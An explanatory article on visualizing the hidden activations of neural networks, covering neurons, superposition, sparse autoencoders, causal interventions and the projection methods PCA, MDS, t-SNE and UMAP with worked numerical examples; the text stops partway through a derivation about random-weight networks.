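# Visualizing Relationships Between Learned Representations and Between Neurons: Projections, Clusters and Directed Graphs

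## Activations, neurons and connections

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this by multiplying and adding numbers, and training on examples sets the numbers it multiplies by. For each input, the program computes thousands or millions of intermediate values. Anyone with access to the network can record all of them, but people learn very little from reading the raw numbers, so researchers visualize them with scatter plots in which nearby points stand for similar things, clusters, and diagrams with arrows from one part of the network to the next.

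Two papers from 2016 show the main approaches. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, used scatter plots to show which inputs a network represents similarly and which of its neurons behave similarly. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Liu, Shi and colleagues, drew an image classifier as a graph with neurons as its nodes. Later work has applied both approaches to language models.

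### Neurons and layers

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each observation. An observation is one input to the network: an image, say, or a text up to a given token (a word or piece of a word). Neurons come in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it. In the notation of Rauber and colleagues, neuron j first computes a weighted input

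zⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the output of neuron k in the previous layer, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from k to j, and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. With a positive weight, activity in k pushes j up; with a negative weight it pushes j down. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such bend in the function, a stack of layers would do no more than a single weighted sum.

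A layer's activation vector is the list of all its neurons' outputs for one observation. This vector is the layer's learned representation of the observation, since it depends only on the input and on numbers set by training. One network that Rauber and colleagues trained has four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,000 neurons each. It takes in a handwritten digit as 784 pixel values and converts it into four successive lists of 1,000 numbers.

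A convolutional network, the usual image classifier of that period, applies the same small window of weights at every position in the image, so a pattern has the same effect wherever it occurs. Pooling layers shrink the result, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small region, and a few fully connected layers then classify the image.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps one vector per token and adds to it block by block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each block has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP then processes each token's stream separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

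r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

with r for the stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output of block i. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself.

The neurons of a transformer are inside its MLPs. Even a small model has many of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the same sense. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation preserves the distances between vectors while changing their individual coordinates. An MLP neuron is a less arbitrary unit than a coordinate of the stream, because the activation function is applied to each neuron separately.

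### The activation matrix

The activation vectors of several observations, stacked together, form an activation matrix with one row per observation and one column per neuron. The example below has four observations and a layer of four neurons.

| Observation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

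Comparing rows shows how representations relate to each other. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. A and B differ by 1, 2, −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 7, so their distance is √7, or about 2.65. The other distances, calculated the same way, are √6 (2.45) for BC, √7 for CD, 5 for both AC and BD, and √54 (7.35) for AD. The four observations therefore form a nearly straight chain from A to D, since AB, BC and CD add up to 7.74, only slightly more than the direct distance of 7.35.

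Comparing columns shows how neurons relate to each other. Correlation is a better measure for this than Euclidean distance because it is unaffected by scale. Neuron 2 always outputs exactly twice what neuron 1 does, yet their columns are √14 apart, while the column of neuron 4, which has no such relation to neuron 1, is only √10 from neuron 1's. The correlation is 1 between neurons 1 and 2, −1 between neuron 3 and either of them, and 0 between neuron 4 and each of the others. Rauber and colleagues use correlation to compare neurons for their scatter plots, and they treat a strong negative correlation as a close relationship too.

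All of these numbers depend on both the network and the set of observations. Adding a fifth observation may change the correlations even though the network stays the same. Conventions for the matrix also differ. In the one that Liu and colleagues display, each row is a neuron and each column holds averages over one class of images.

### Why the connections form an acyclic graph

The matrix records the neurons' outputs but not how the neurons connect. The weights contain that information, and the natural way to draw it is as a directed graph, which consists of nodes with arrows between them. A directed graph is acyclic, or a DAG, if following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Liu and colleagues make each neuron a node and each connection an arrow.

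The graph of one forward pass, the computation from a single input to its output, is always a DAG. If the layers are numbered in order, every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, so no path can return to its starting node. This also holds for connections that skip layers, as in the residual stream. In a transformer that generates text, the nodes are units at particular token positions, and attention carries information only from a position to itself or to later ones. When the model feeds its output back in as the next token, that token occupies a new position with new nodes, so no loop forms.

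Recurrent networks are the exception, since they process a sequence step by step and pass activations from one step to the next. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes that these connections may form cycles, including an arrow from a neuron to itself. Such a neuron's output at step 2 depends on its output at step 1, but the drawing shows both as the same node. Unrolling the network over time gives each step its own copy of every neuron, with the same weights in each copy. The self-arrow then becomes an arrow from each copy of the neuron to its copy at the next step. *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) proves that, under its general definition of a recurrent network, unrolling always produces a DAG.

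### Neurons with several meanings, and sparse features

Some nodes of that graph, and some columns of the matrix, stand for one thing, but others stand for several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one angle, and supports this interpretation with several independent tests. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one, in a small language model, that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests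 and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with only two coordinates can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first coordinate responds to all three features. When feature 1 alone is present, the layer's vector has a dot product of 1 with feature 1's direction and −½ with each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the next layer recovers the right answer. When features 1 and 2 occur together, each reads as ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works well as long as features seldom coincide. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data. When features were often present, a network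 represented only the two most important of five features. As features became rarer, it represented more of them, but they interfered with each other.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues removed superposition by forcing networks to have very few active neurons, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with the example of a single on–off neuron. Suppose four equally likely features never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two and the model gives their tokens equal probability, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

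A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second, smaller program that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished network, and it approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it present in x, which the autoencoder computes with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training penalizes both the squared error of the approximation and the sum of the amounts, which drives most of the amounts to zero. The resulting directions are sparse features, which are active on few inputs and often have a nameable meaning. The matrix above can be written this way using the directions (1, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Row A is three times the first plus the third, row B is twice the first plus the second, and every row uses at most two directions. The first direction combines neurons 1 and 2 into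 one feature. This example has fewer features than neurons, but real dictionaries usually have more. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

Automated scoring in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rated such features as easier to interpret than the directions other methods found. It is much more doubtful that they are the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in the dictionary, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. A dictionary can also fit the activations fairly well without finding the true features. In a synthetic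 test where those features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a dictionary that accounted for about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true features. One variant recovered nearly all of them, but its score fell to 43% when some features were rarer than others. A sparse feature is best treated as a useful coordinate that depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

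The case against studying single neurons has weakened. Arora and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference when all the others were held at their average values, so neurons gave as compact a description as sparse features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons are roughly as interpretable as learned features if one looks only at the inputs that activate them most strongly. Across their full range of activity, neurons still have multiple meanings.

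### Similar activity, strong connection, causal effect

Two points close together in a plot look "related", and so do two nodes joined by a thick line, but the word covers three different things. Neuron 5, in the next layer, has weights 0.5, 0, −1 and 2 from neurons 1 to 4 and no bias. Its weighted input is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 on A, 0 on B, −1.5 on C and −1 on D, so after the ReLU it is active only on A. Silencing a neuron means setting its output to zero and rerunning the rest of the computation.

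| | Correlation with neuron 5 | Weight to neuron 5 | Change in neuron 5 on A after silencing | Change on D after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.77 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.58 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Neuron 2 correlates with neuron 5 as strongly as neuron 1 does but has no influence on it. Olah and colleagues give the realistic example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which could correlate highly and still differ in important ways. Neuron 4 has the largest weight and the weakest correlation. On D, neuron 4 is active and its connection is strong, but silencing it does not change neuron 5's output, because the weighted input drops from −1 to −3 and the ReLU returns zero for both.

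A weight describes the effect one neuron could have on another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) better estimate the effect on a given prompt by multiplying the weight by the source unit's activation, so a connection from an inactive unit has a value of zero. Because they compute these values in a simplified stand-in for the language model, they check them by changing activations in the model itself and measuring the results. Such interventions directly test causal effects. They are unusually easy to perform in neural networks because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes, researchers can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them.

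Causal effects can also pass through intermediate neurons, so two nodes with no arrow between them may still influence each other's contribution to the output. The result of an intervention depends on the value the experimenter substitutes for a neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues mostly use the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but it may put the network in a state that no real input produces.

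## How projection methods place activation vectors on a plane

A layer of 1,000 neurons gives each observation an activation vector, which is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A projection assigns each vector a point in the plane, but it can't keep all the relationships between the vectors. For instance, 1,001 points in a 1,000-dimensional space can all be the same distance from each other, but at most three points in a plane can. Projection methods differ in which relationships they keep, so the same activations can look quite different from one method to the next.

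*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) divides projection into two phases. In the relationship phase, the program builds a record of how the vectors relate, such as a table of distances or a graph that links each vector to its neighbours. In the mapping phase, it arranges points in the plane to match that record. Structure missing from the record can appear in the plot only by accident. Multidimensional scaling, t-SNE and UMAP work this way. Principal component analysis is simpler, since it applies the same formula to each vector.

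### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the viewing angle from which a cloud of vectors looks most spread out. The program first subtracts the average vector x̄ from every vector, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. It then finds the direction u₁ along which the vectors have the greatest variance, and the direction u₂ with the greatest variance among those at right angles to u₁. Both directions have length 1. The position of observation i is

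yᵢ = (u₁ · (xᵢ − x̄), u₂ · (xᵢ − x̄))

The four observations in the activation matrix are A = (3, 6, 0, 1), B = (2, 4, 1, 0), C = (1, 2, 2, 0) and D = (0, 0, 3, 1). Their coordinates on the plot are measured from their average, (1.5, 3, 1.5, 0.5). The first component is (1, 2, −1, 0) divided by √6, and it gives A, B, C and D the horizontal coordinates 3.67, 1.22, −1.22 and −3.67. The second component is neuron 4 alone, and it gives them the vertical coordinates 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The four points form a shallow arc. The first component accounts for 97% of the variance and the second for the remaining 3%, so the plot reproduces all six pairwise distances exactly.

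Real activations vary in many directions, so two components may show only a small part of the variance. One remedy is to plot more components. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) reduced activations of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa to six components and plotted all 15 pairs of components.

PCA has some practical advantages because its formula is fixed. Each direction contains a weight for every neuron, so researchers can look up which neurons move a point to the right. They can also use the same two directions to plot new observations, and so compare activations before and after an intervention on the same axes. PCA never lengthens distances, so two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are in the plot. But points that are far apart in the layer can overlap in the plot if they differ only in the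 discarded directions. A direction can also have large variance without mattering to the network.

### Multidimensional scaling

Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances dᵢⱼ between all pairs of observations. It looks for positions whose distances in the plane match the table, usually by minimizing the stress

Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

The program starts with some arrangement and repeatedly moves the points to lower this sum. For the four observations above, the sum can reach zero, with the points forming the same arc as in PCA. If four observations are all at distance 1 from each other, the best arrangement is a square with sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21. Every distance is then somewhat wrong, and four of the pairs look closer than the other two although all six are equally far apart in the data.

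In MDS, an error of 1 adds the same amount to the stress whether the true distance is 2 or 50. A drawing can therefore have low stress and still distort the short distances between close neighbours by a large proportion. MDS suits questions about the overall arrangement better than questions about which observations are nearest. It needs only the table of distances, so it also works for neurons compared by correlation.

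Classical MDS, an older variant, computes positions directly from the table of distances. If the distances are Euclidean, it produces the same plot as PCA. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) describe both as linear methods that focus on keeping dissimilar observations far apart. They argue that when observations lie on a curved surface in the high-dimensional space, it is usually more important to keep very similar observations close together, which a linear map typically can't do.

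### t-SNE

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, replaces distances with probabilities of being neighbours. For each observation i, it imagines a bell curve centred on xᵢ and computes the affinity

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

This is the probability of picking j as a neighbour of i, and σᵢ sets the width of the curve. With 2σ² = 7, the affinities from A are as follows.

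| | Squared distance from A | exp(−distance² / 7) | Affinity from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 0.3679 | 0.928 |
| C | 25 | 0.0281 | 0.071 |
| D | 54 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

C is less than twice as far from A as B is, but its affinity is 13 times smaller.

The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is 2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the affinities in bits. Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. If a point had equal affinities to five others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 5. Point A has one dominant neighbour, so its affinities have an entropy of about 0.38 bits and a perplexity of about 1.3. Perplexity can range from 1 to one less than the number of observations, and van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

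The program searches for a separate width for each observation so that all have the same perplexity. With A's width, B would have a perplexity of about 2.3, because A and C are both close to it. Reducing that to 1.3 requires a much narrower curve, with 2σ² of about 0.4. B's affinity is then 0.926 to C and 0.074 to A, although the two distances, 2.45 and 2.65, hardly differ. Such a low perplexity exaggerates the effect, but t-SNE always measures closeness relative to each point's surroundings, so dense and sparse regions of the layer can look equally dense in the plot.

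The two directions of a pair usually disagree, so the method combines them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of observations. The pair AB gets (0.928 + 0.074) / 8 = 0.125, and BC gets 0.231. Averaging also ensures that an outlier has some influence on the layout. Although an outlier's neighbours assign it almost no affinity, its own affinities still add up to 1.

In the plane, t-SNE computes affinities with a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

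qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The reason is a shortage of room, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but doubling the radius of a disc only quadruples its area. A plot that shows small distances correctly therefore has too little space for all the observations at moderate distances. The Student-t curve falls off much more slowly than the bell curve, so a given affinity corresponds to a larger distance in the plot. If B is at distance 1 from A in the plot, a bell curve would reproduce the ratio of A's affinities to B and C by placing C at distance 1.9 from A, in proportion to the original distances. The Student-t curve would place C at distance 5.0. Wide gaps in t-SNE plots are partly a result of using the Student-t curve.

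The program then moves the points to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Pairs whose affinity in the plot is too low attract each other, and pairs whose affinity is too high repel each other. t-SNE penalizes separating true neighbours much more than placing points that are not neighbours close together. If a pair has p = 0.2 and the plot gives it q = 0.01, its term in the measure is 0.2 ln 20, or about 0.6. With the values reversed, the term is about −0.03. The second error still increases the total slightly, because the affinities in the plot must add up to 1 and the excess comes from other pairs.

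Optimization usually begins with early exaggeration, which temporarily multiplies all the pᵢⱼ by a constant to draw neighbouring points together. It ends at a local minimum that depends on the starting positions, so plots differ between runs unless the runs start from the same positions. Discussing t-SNE's predecessor, van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in running the program several times and keeping the best plot, since the aim is to see structure in the existing data, not to predict new data.

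t-SNE also discards the absolute size of distances. A constant added to every squared distance cancels in the formula for p(j|i). *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to construct misleading plots.

### UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) first builds a graph in which each observation has links to its k nearest neighbours. Much of McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, is a derivation from topology, but they also describe the method simply as the construction and drawing of a weighted graph. The weight of the link from i to j is

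w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so no observation ends up isolated. The program chooses σᵢ so that the k weights from i add up to log₂ k.

With k = 3, the weights from A are 1 to B, 0.41 to C and 0.17 to D, which add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The weight from B to A is only 0.58, since C is slightly closer to B. UMAP merges the two weights a and b of a pair into a + b − ab, which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. This gives 1 for AB, BC and CD, so the three links of the chain become equally strong. In a real plot, with thousands of observations and perhaps 15 neighbours each, most pairs have no link.

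For the layout, UMAP converts the distance between two points in the plane into a strength v = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), with constants a and b that set the shape of the curve. (These are different from the two weights above.) With a = b = 1, it is the Student-t curve of t-SNE before normalization. The program then minimizes

Σ [w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))]

over all pairs. The first term penalizes linked points that are far apart, and the second penalizes unlinked points that are close. To save time, the program pulls linked points together and pushes each of them away from a few randomly chosen others, without going through every pair. It usually starts from a layout that it computes from the graph itself, which makes the result more stable than a random start, but the random sampling still makes each run different.

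The user has two main settings:

- The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the structure that the graph records. Small values capture fine detail but tend to break the graph into many separate pieces, and they can turn random variation into apparent structure. Large values capture the broad arrangement and average out the detail.
- The minimum distance determines how tightly points can pack in the plot. The program fits a and b to a curve that stays at 1 up to this distance and falls exponentially beyond it, so moving linked points closer than the minimum brings little benefit. Low values give dense clumps, and high values spread the points out. McInnes and colleagues consider it an essentially aesthetic setting.

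The number of neighbours changes the relationships the program records. The minimum distance changes only how the program draws them, so how tight a clump looks depends partly on the user's preference.

UMAP is popular partly because it is fast. In tests by McInnes and colleagues, UMAP took 87 seconds to process 70,000 images of handwritten digits, while the fastest t-SNE program they tested took 292 seconds. They advise care with fewer than about 500 observations, because the approximations that make UMAP fast can harm the layout of small datasets.

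### Choices before projecting

Before using any of these methods, the researcher has to decide which activations to include in the matrix. For a simple image classifier, this mostly means choosing a layer. Rauber and colleagues recorded only fully connected layers, on 2,000 test images. For a transformer, the researcher also has to choose token positions and points within each block. Ning and colleagues recorded six points per block: the outputs of the normalization steps before attention and before the MLP, the outputs of attention and the MLP themselves, and the residual stream after each addition. For LLaMa's 32 blocks and 131,072 tokens of text, that comes to about 25 million vectors. They fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 vectors and displayed another 500,000. For their PCA plots, they averaged over texts or token positions, which makes the plots readable but removes the variation between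 the items averaged.

Researchers often shrink activation vectors with PCA before applying a slower method. Ning and colleagues, for example, reduced LLaMa's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512. This step usually changes the result little, but McInnes and colleagues report that it destroyed much of the structure in a collection of photographs of 100 rotating objects.

Centring, which subtracts the average vector, doesn't change Euclidean distances, so it doesn't affect MDS, t-SNE or UMAP when they use those distances, but it does affect PCA. Ning and colleagues didn't centre their data because they wanted to preserve the position of the origin, where all activations are zero. Without centring, the first direction has to account for the cloud's distance from the origin as well as its spread, and the four example observations need three directions instead of two.

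The choice of distance can change which observations are neighbours. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and cosine distance is 1 minus that value. Both compare only the vectors' directions. Observation B's nearest neighbour is C by Euclidean distance but A by cosine distance, which is 0.03 from B to A and 0.13 from B to C. Scaling every vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as cosine distance.

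Ning and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and LLaMa, the vector at the first token position is far longer than the others through the middle layers. In LLaMa, this happens for the vast majority of tokens in the vocabulary when they come first. A few such vectors can squeeze all the rest into a small part of a PCA plot, so the researchers often omitted the first position or scaled all vectors to length 1. Cosine distance also removes the effect of length, but in three of six UMAP runs on LLaMa, a few points with unusual directions still compressed the rest of the plot.

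A different problem comes from single coordinates with very large values, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. They studied four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In GPT-2's final layer, random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, a single coordinate contributed over 99%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from a single coordinate was about 3%.

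A large contribution to the average may be harmless, since a coordinate might raise every similarity by the same amount. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinates and measured how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. In BERT's second-to-last layer, with one coordinate removed, the rest explained only 5% of the variation. A few coordinates can also dominate Euclidean distance, but not always in the same layers. In layer 9 of GPT-2, Euclidean distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. In BERT's final layer, removing one coordinate hardly affected Euclidean distances (99% explained) but drastically changed cosine similarities (21%).

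Adding a fifth neuron to the four-observation example can affect Euclidean and cosine distances differently. If it outputs 100 on every observation, the Euclidean distances stay the same because the constant cancels, but the cosine similarity of A and D rises from 0.05 to 0.997. If it outputs 100 on A and C but 80 on B and D, A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance changes from B to C. The neuron would also dominate the first principal component. Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't solve this, because it shrinks all the coordinates of a vector by the same factor.

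These coordinates affect the distances between vectors much more than they affect the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant ones to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions barely changed. The difference was smaller in BERT. The large values mostly occurred at full stops and the first token position, so a scatter plot of the raw vectors could show little more than punctuation and position.

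One remedy for rogue dimensions is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT, cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had exceptionally high variance.

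Standardization also enlarges coordinates that vary very little. In the four-observation example, neuron 4 accounts for 3% of the total variance before standardization and 25% after it. The distances AB and BC change from nearly equal (2.65 and 2.45) to clearly different (2.53 and 1.55). If neuron 4 carries only noise, this makes the plot worse. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, so standardizing a rotated residual stream gives different distances from standardizing the original. It seems sensible to check the variance of each coordinate first and standardize when a few of them dominate.

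### Measuring the quality of a projection

Some quality measures, such as the stress that MDS minimizes, compare the plot with the original vectors, while others compare it with class labels. A stress value is hard to interpret by itself; van der Hoorn and colleagues ask what a stress of 0.2 is supposed to mean.

Trustworthiness and continuity compare neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when the plot contains false neighbours, points that are close in the plot but not in the original space. For n observations and neighbourhoods of size k, with k less than n/2, it is

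T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers the points j that are among i's k nearest in the plot but not in the original space, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the original space. A false neighbour therefore adds a larger penalty the further down that ranking it is. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it falls when true neighbours are missing from the neighbourhood in the plot. Both measures range from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For example, plotting the four observations by neuron 4 alone places A and D together at 1 and B and C together at 0. With k = 1, B and C are correct neighbours, but A and D are each other's most distant observation in the original space, with rank 3. The penalty is (2 / 16) × (2 + 2) = 0.5, so trustworthiness is 0.5.

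The neighbourhood hit and the silhouette score both require class labels. The neighbourhood hit for a point is the share of its k nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the point's own class, and the plot's score is the average over all points. Rauber and colleagues use k = 6. With ten classes of equal size, a random arrangement would score about 10%. The silhouette score for a point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its class and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other class. It ranges from −1 to 1.

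An accurate projection can score low on a measure that uses class labels. Suppose A and B belong to one class and C and D to another. The PCA plot of these observations reproduces every distance exactly, so its trustworthiness and continuity are both 1. Its neighbourhood hit with k = 1 is only 50%, because B and C are in different classes but are each other's nearest neighbours, both in the original data and in the plot.

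Van der Hoorn and colleagues test whether the data or the drawing is responsible for poor class separation by comparing the labels with the relationships that t-SNE or UMAP computes before drawing anything. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to its own class, and recall reflects how many members of that class it has links to. With the t-SNE affinities calculated above, A has a precision of 0.93 and B only 0.34, so a plot that mixed the classes around B would reflect those affinities. If precision and recall are high but the classes don't separate in the plot, the mapping phase is the cause.

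| Measure | What it compares | Needs class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Distances in the plot and in the original space | No |
| Trustworthiness | Neighbours in the plot and their original ranks | No |
| Continuity | Original neighbours and their ranks in the plot | No |
| Neighbourhood hit | Neighbours in the plot and their classes | Yes |
| Silhouette score | Distances within a class and to the nearest other class | Yes |
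| Precision and recall | Computed relationships and classes | Yes |

### How to read position, distance and empty space

The same arrangement of dots supports different conclusions depending on the method behind it.

| | Axes and position | Distance between points | Empty space |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Each axis is a weighted sum of neurons, so a coordinate is a measurement | A lower limit on the original distance | No observation has that combination of the two coordinates |
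| MDS | Arbitrary; one can rotate or mirror the plot | An estimate of the original distance, too long or too short | Probably a real separation, if the stress is low |
| t-SNE | No meaning; only a point's surroundings matter | Short distances suggest high affinity; long ones have no scale | Low affinity between the groups on either side; the width is not a measurement |
| UMAP | No meaning, as with t-SNE | Short distances suggest links in the graph; long ones have no reliable scale | Few or weak links across the gap; the width depends partly on the settings |

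A visual cluster is a group of points that looks separate from the rest in the plot, whether or not it is separate in the original space. In a PCA plot, a gap between two visual clusters is a real gap along the directions shown, but groups that differ in other directions may overlap. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, a visual cluster suggests that its members are closer to each other than to outsiders, relative to the distances typical of their neighbourhood, but the plot doesn't show by how much. Rauber and colleagues also use the term visual outliers for points whose neighbours in the plot belong to a different class. Checking whether such a point is also unusual in the layer itself requires the original vectors.

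## What projections of hidden layers have shown

Before 2016, machine learning papers occasionally included a scatter plot of a hidden layer, mostly to illustrate that a model worked. Rauber and colleagues, whose paper was printed in January 2017, believed theirs was the first detailed analysis of what people can learn from such plots. Later studies extended the method to whole training runs and to language models. The most convincing studies used a plot to make a prediction, then tested it by changing the input, the network or an activation.

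### Class separation before and after training

Rauber and colleagues used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and cars). On each collection they trained a multilayer perceptron, with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and a convolutional network. The convolutional network has four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected hidden layers, the second with 512 neurons.

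For each collection, they picked 2,000 test images at random and used the same images in every plot of test data. They computed the positions with t-SNE at its default settings, coloured each point by its true class and marked misclassified images with triangles. The table gives the neighbourhood hit, with k = 6, for the main plots. The SVHN accuracies are for the full test set, and those for the other two collections are for the plotted images.

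| Dataset | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron before training, last hidden layer | 83.78% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron after training, last hidden layer | 98.36% | 99.15% |
| SVHN | Perceptron before training, last hidden layer | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN | Perceptron after training, first hidden layer | 52.78% | 77.38% |
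| SVHN | Perceptron after training, last hidden layer | 67% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | Convolutional network after training, last hidden layer | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network after training, last hidden layer | 53.43% | 78.7% |

A score of 83.78% is surprisingly high for a perceptron with random weights, since chance is about 10%. t-SNE doesn't use the class labels, so the classes must already be fairly separate in the layer. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers* (2020), trained networks of the same two designs and saw the same separation. They attribute it to the data, because MNIST classes are already separable and multiplying the pixels by random weights doesn't change that.

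A short calculation shows why. Take two images x and x′, and a neuron in the first hidden layer whose weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance s². Its weighted inputs for the two images differ by Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ), and the expected square of that difference is

s² Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² = s² ‖x − x′‖²

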